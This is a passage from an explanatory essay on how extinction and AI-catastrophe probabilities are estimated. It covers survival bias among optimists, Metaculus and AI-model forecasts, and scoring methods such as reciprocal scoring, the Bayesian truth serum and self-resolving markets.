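Lawrence Blume and David Easley had reached a less encouraging result in 1992. In their model, everyone saved the same fixed share of their wealth, and an investor with accurate beliefs could still end up poorer than one with wrong beliefs whose investments grew faster. In 2006 they reconciled the two results. If people can trade on every event and choose how much to save, who keeps any wealth in the long run depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. But people with inaccurate beliefs can end up richer than those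 with accurate ones when some trades are impossible.

The conditions for the encouraging result don't hold for doom. Nobody can buy anything to use after doom, and someone who fears doom saves as little as a very impatient person would, even if the fear is justified.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist start with equal savings and live off them. The optimist puts the risk of doom at 0.1% a year and the pessimist at 5%. They are equally patient, can borrow and lend at the same rate, and get the same benefit from each doubling of spending. The consumption Euler equation implies that each person's spending grows each year by a factor proportional to their own estimate of the chance of surviving that year. The optimist's wealth relative to the pessimist's grows by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 5% a year. After twenty years the optimist is 2.7 times as rich and owns 73% of their combined wealth.

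Suppose the pessimist is right, and the world has only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. Anyone alive after twenty years to compare the two will still see a rich optimist and a poor pessimist, because nobody will be around to compare them if the world ends.

The optimist's lead is some evidence for the optimist's view. Twenty years of survival are 2.7 times as likely if the optimist is right as if the pessimist is, so an onlooker should multiply the odds in the optimist's favor by 2.7. But in an ordinary market, someone who got rich by luck can later lose the money to people who understood the risk, while an optimist about doom never has to pay it back because extinction would leave no one to collect.

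Forecasting records have the same weakness. If a site asked every year whether AI would kill everyone by December, the optimist would score better in every year that people survived. If the site gave more weight to people with good records, its published estimate would move towards the optimist's, even if the pessimist was right.

### What the current figures measure

By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered the 2017 Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* The crowd's estimate was a 1% chance of extinction from any cause. It was also 1% in January 2025, with a range of 0.1% to 8%.

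The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes estimates from AI forecasters in the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO in September. AIRO's main forecasts are for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction. The institute had asked its panel of human experts similar questions in May and June.

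| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Human extinction, any cause | | | 1% |
| Metaculus users | Population falls by at least 10% within five years | | | 33% |
| AIRO's AI models | Catastrophe kills at least 10%, any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Expert panel | Catastrophe kills at least 10%, any cause | | 4.2% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
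| Expert panel | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Crowd estimates depend heavily on the event being forecast. Metaculus users think a 10% fall in population is 33 times as likely as extinction, so most of them must expect humanity to survive such a disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) started with forecasts from four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model does its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of their forecasts. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models make new forecasts every week, which may be why Harford later gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%.

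AI models don't need money, so the survival problem doesn't affect them as it does a human bettor, who can't use a payment that arrives after doom. But their 6% estimate has other weaknesses. It may partly repeat human estimates, because the models were trained on what people have written about AI risk. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, and both companies have an interest in what the public thinks about the danger.

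It also isn't clear how far the models' skill extends. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of ordinary forecasting questions. But Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems that do this well are usually specialised forecasters, and that general models like AIRO's are about six months behind them. The best human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics this year, and AI has now solved one.

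Alexander also reports that when the institute tested AI models about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. AIRO relies on such questions to connect risk with progress. When each model assumed faster progress over the next six months than it had rated likely, its estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. Today's models may be better at conditional questions, but that factor still deserves less trust than the 0.47% estimate it multiplies.

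### Paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome

Researchers have invented ways to pay people for good answers even when nobody can check those answers against the facts. The payment depends on what other people answer, so people can receive it next week, while they can still spend it. Three of these methods could be used to estimate the risk of AI doom.

#### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best prediction of their median is your own estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

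But people can settle on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero. If all three give the same answer, nobody gains by being the only one to change. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

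That last assumption is the weak one for doom. The two sides in the 2023 project studied the question at length and still gave very different answers. A pessimist who believes the risk is 40% but expects the other team's median to be 3% should write 3%, so the payment would remove the disagreement from the figures without changing anyone's mind.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast events such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. The two groups with an incentive did about equally well on the main measure of accuracy, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which accounted for how uncertain people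 were, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they respect. But as Lehmann notes, the participants could assume that superforecasters were close to the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for a prize that depended on the actual results. No panel has a track record on extinction that would earn the same respect, and there will never be results that give its members a reason to forecast honestly.

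In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for extinction risk. They would use it to estimate probabilities and to judge which questions are informative and which policies would reduce the danger. They think even modest gains, limited to planning one to five years ahead, would be worthwhile because so many lives are at stake.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

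In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method in which people say what they think and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted and if their prediction of the group's answers is accurate.

Suppose researchers ask whether the chance of doom by 2100 is above 10%. Everyone predicts that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who said yes scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, for their own answer, and each person who said no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13.

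Answering honestly is the best strategy under this rule if everyone starts from the same prior. Someone whose evidence points to danger will think that others have probably seen similar evidence, so they will expect "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group expects, which makes "yes" their best answer. This argument doesn't apply to pessimists who think they started from a different prior. They have no such reason to expect extra yes answers, and may know that few people share their view.

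The method has done fairly well in experiments, but few test the scoring itself. Researchers usually tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that it works. In one study, people who were told this claimed to recognise fewer made-up names. In another, 81% of students said they would vote to donate money when the vote was imaginary, compared with 40% when it was real. Promising students that honesty would pay lowered the imaginary-vote figure to 66%. The results for forecasting are weaker. When researchers used the method to predict American football games, even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

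#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market may close at random. When it does, the last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast closer to where it ended. If someone moves it from q to q′ and the final forecast is r, their payment is proportional to

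r × ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)).

With $100 at stake, someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns $12.55 if the last forecast is 30%, and loses $3.67 if it is 10%. The last person to forecast should be the best informed, because they have seen everyone else's forecasts and have evidence of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best strategy if they expect everyone else to be honest. If everyone copies the first number instead, the forecast doesn't improve and nobody earns anything.

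The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior and knows it. Without that assumption, the final forecast depends on who forecasts last. Suppose the forecast is at 5%, and a pessimist who puts the risk at 40% expects it to end at 5%. They would expect to lose $33 by moving it to 40%, so they should leave it alone. They would raise it only if they thought a pessimist like Yudkowsky was likely to forecast last.

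#### When agreement pays better than truth

Lehmann describes a simpler game in which two players see the same picture and score points if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. A laboratory insider would have the same reason to leave out a test result that nobody else had seen. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for an article in an obscure language, but not for a result that a company keeps secret.

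People can also learn to cheat. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, participants played many rounds of a game that paid them for matching reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than true ones, while people on a flat fee told the truth more often. The game made cheating unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. In a more encouraging study, people forecast unlikely events more accurately when they were scored against the crowd's average than when they were paid nothing for accuracy, and about as accurately as when they were scored against the facts. Overall, Lehmann judges the evidence too thin to recommend any of these methods yet.

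### How to read a published probability of extinction

An estimate's meaning depends on the event and date it covers, and even specialists get these wrong. In its announcement of AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute reported Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of human extinction. Conditional questions are especially easy to misread. Metaculus users' median date for the death of the last human is February 2046, but that assumes AI wipes out humanity before 2300.

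A market price for extinction risk should be compared with the price the market would show if nobody were worried. That baseline depends on the time left, the interest on savings and the interest on stakes. A price of 13% in a market with three and a half years to run may contain no information about doom. If the price is 20%, something besides interest is holding it up, but that could be a few people betting to make a point.

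A crowd's median estimate can hide wide disagreement. By January 2025, 44 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Their median was 1%, but their mean was 19.1%. If each answer counted equally, the more worried half must have averaged at least 37%.

*An estimate of extinction risk can change even if the risk hasn't.* A market price can move because the deadline is closer or interest rates have changed. A forecasting site's median can move because new people have joined. AIRO uses the highest-scoring models available, so its estimate can change when a new model replaces an old one.

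A forecaster's good record is limited evidence about extinction risk, because forecasters earn their records on questions that resolve soon and resemble earlier events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has far less precedent than the collapse of the Soviet Union had, and rejects comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. That is a reason to read forecasters' explanations before their numbers, since a reader can check whether the argument for a 6% estimate makes sense but can't wait to see whether the estimate was right.
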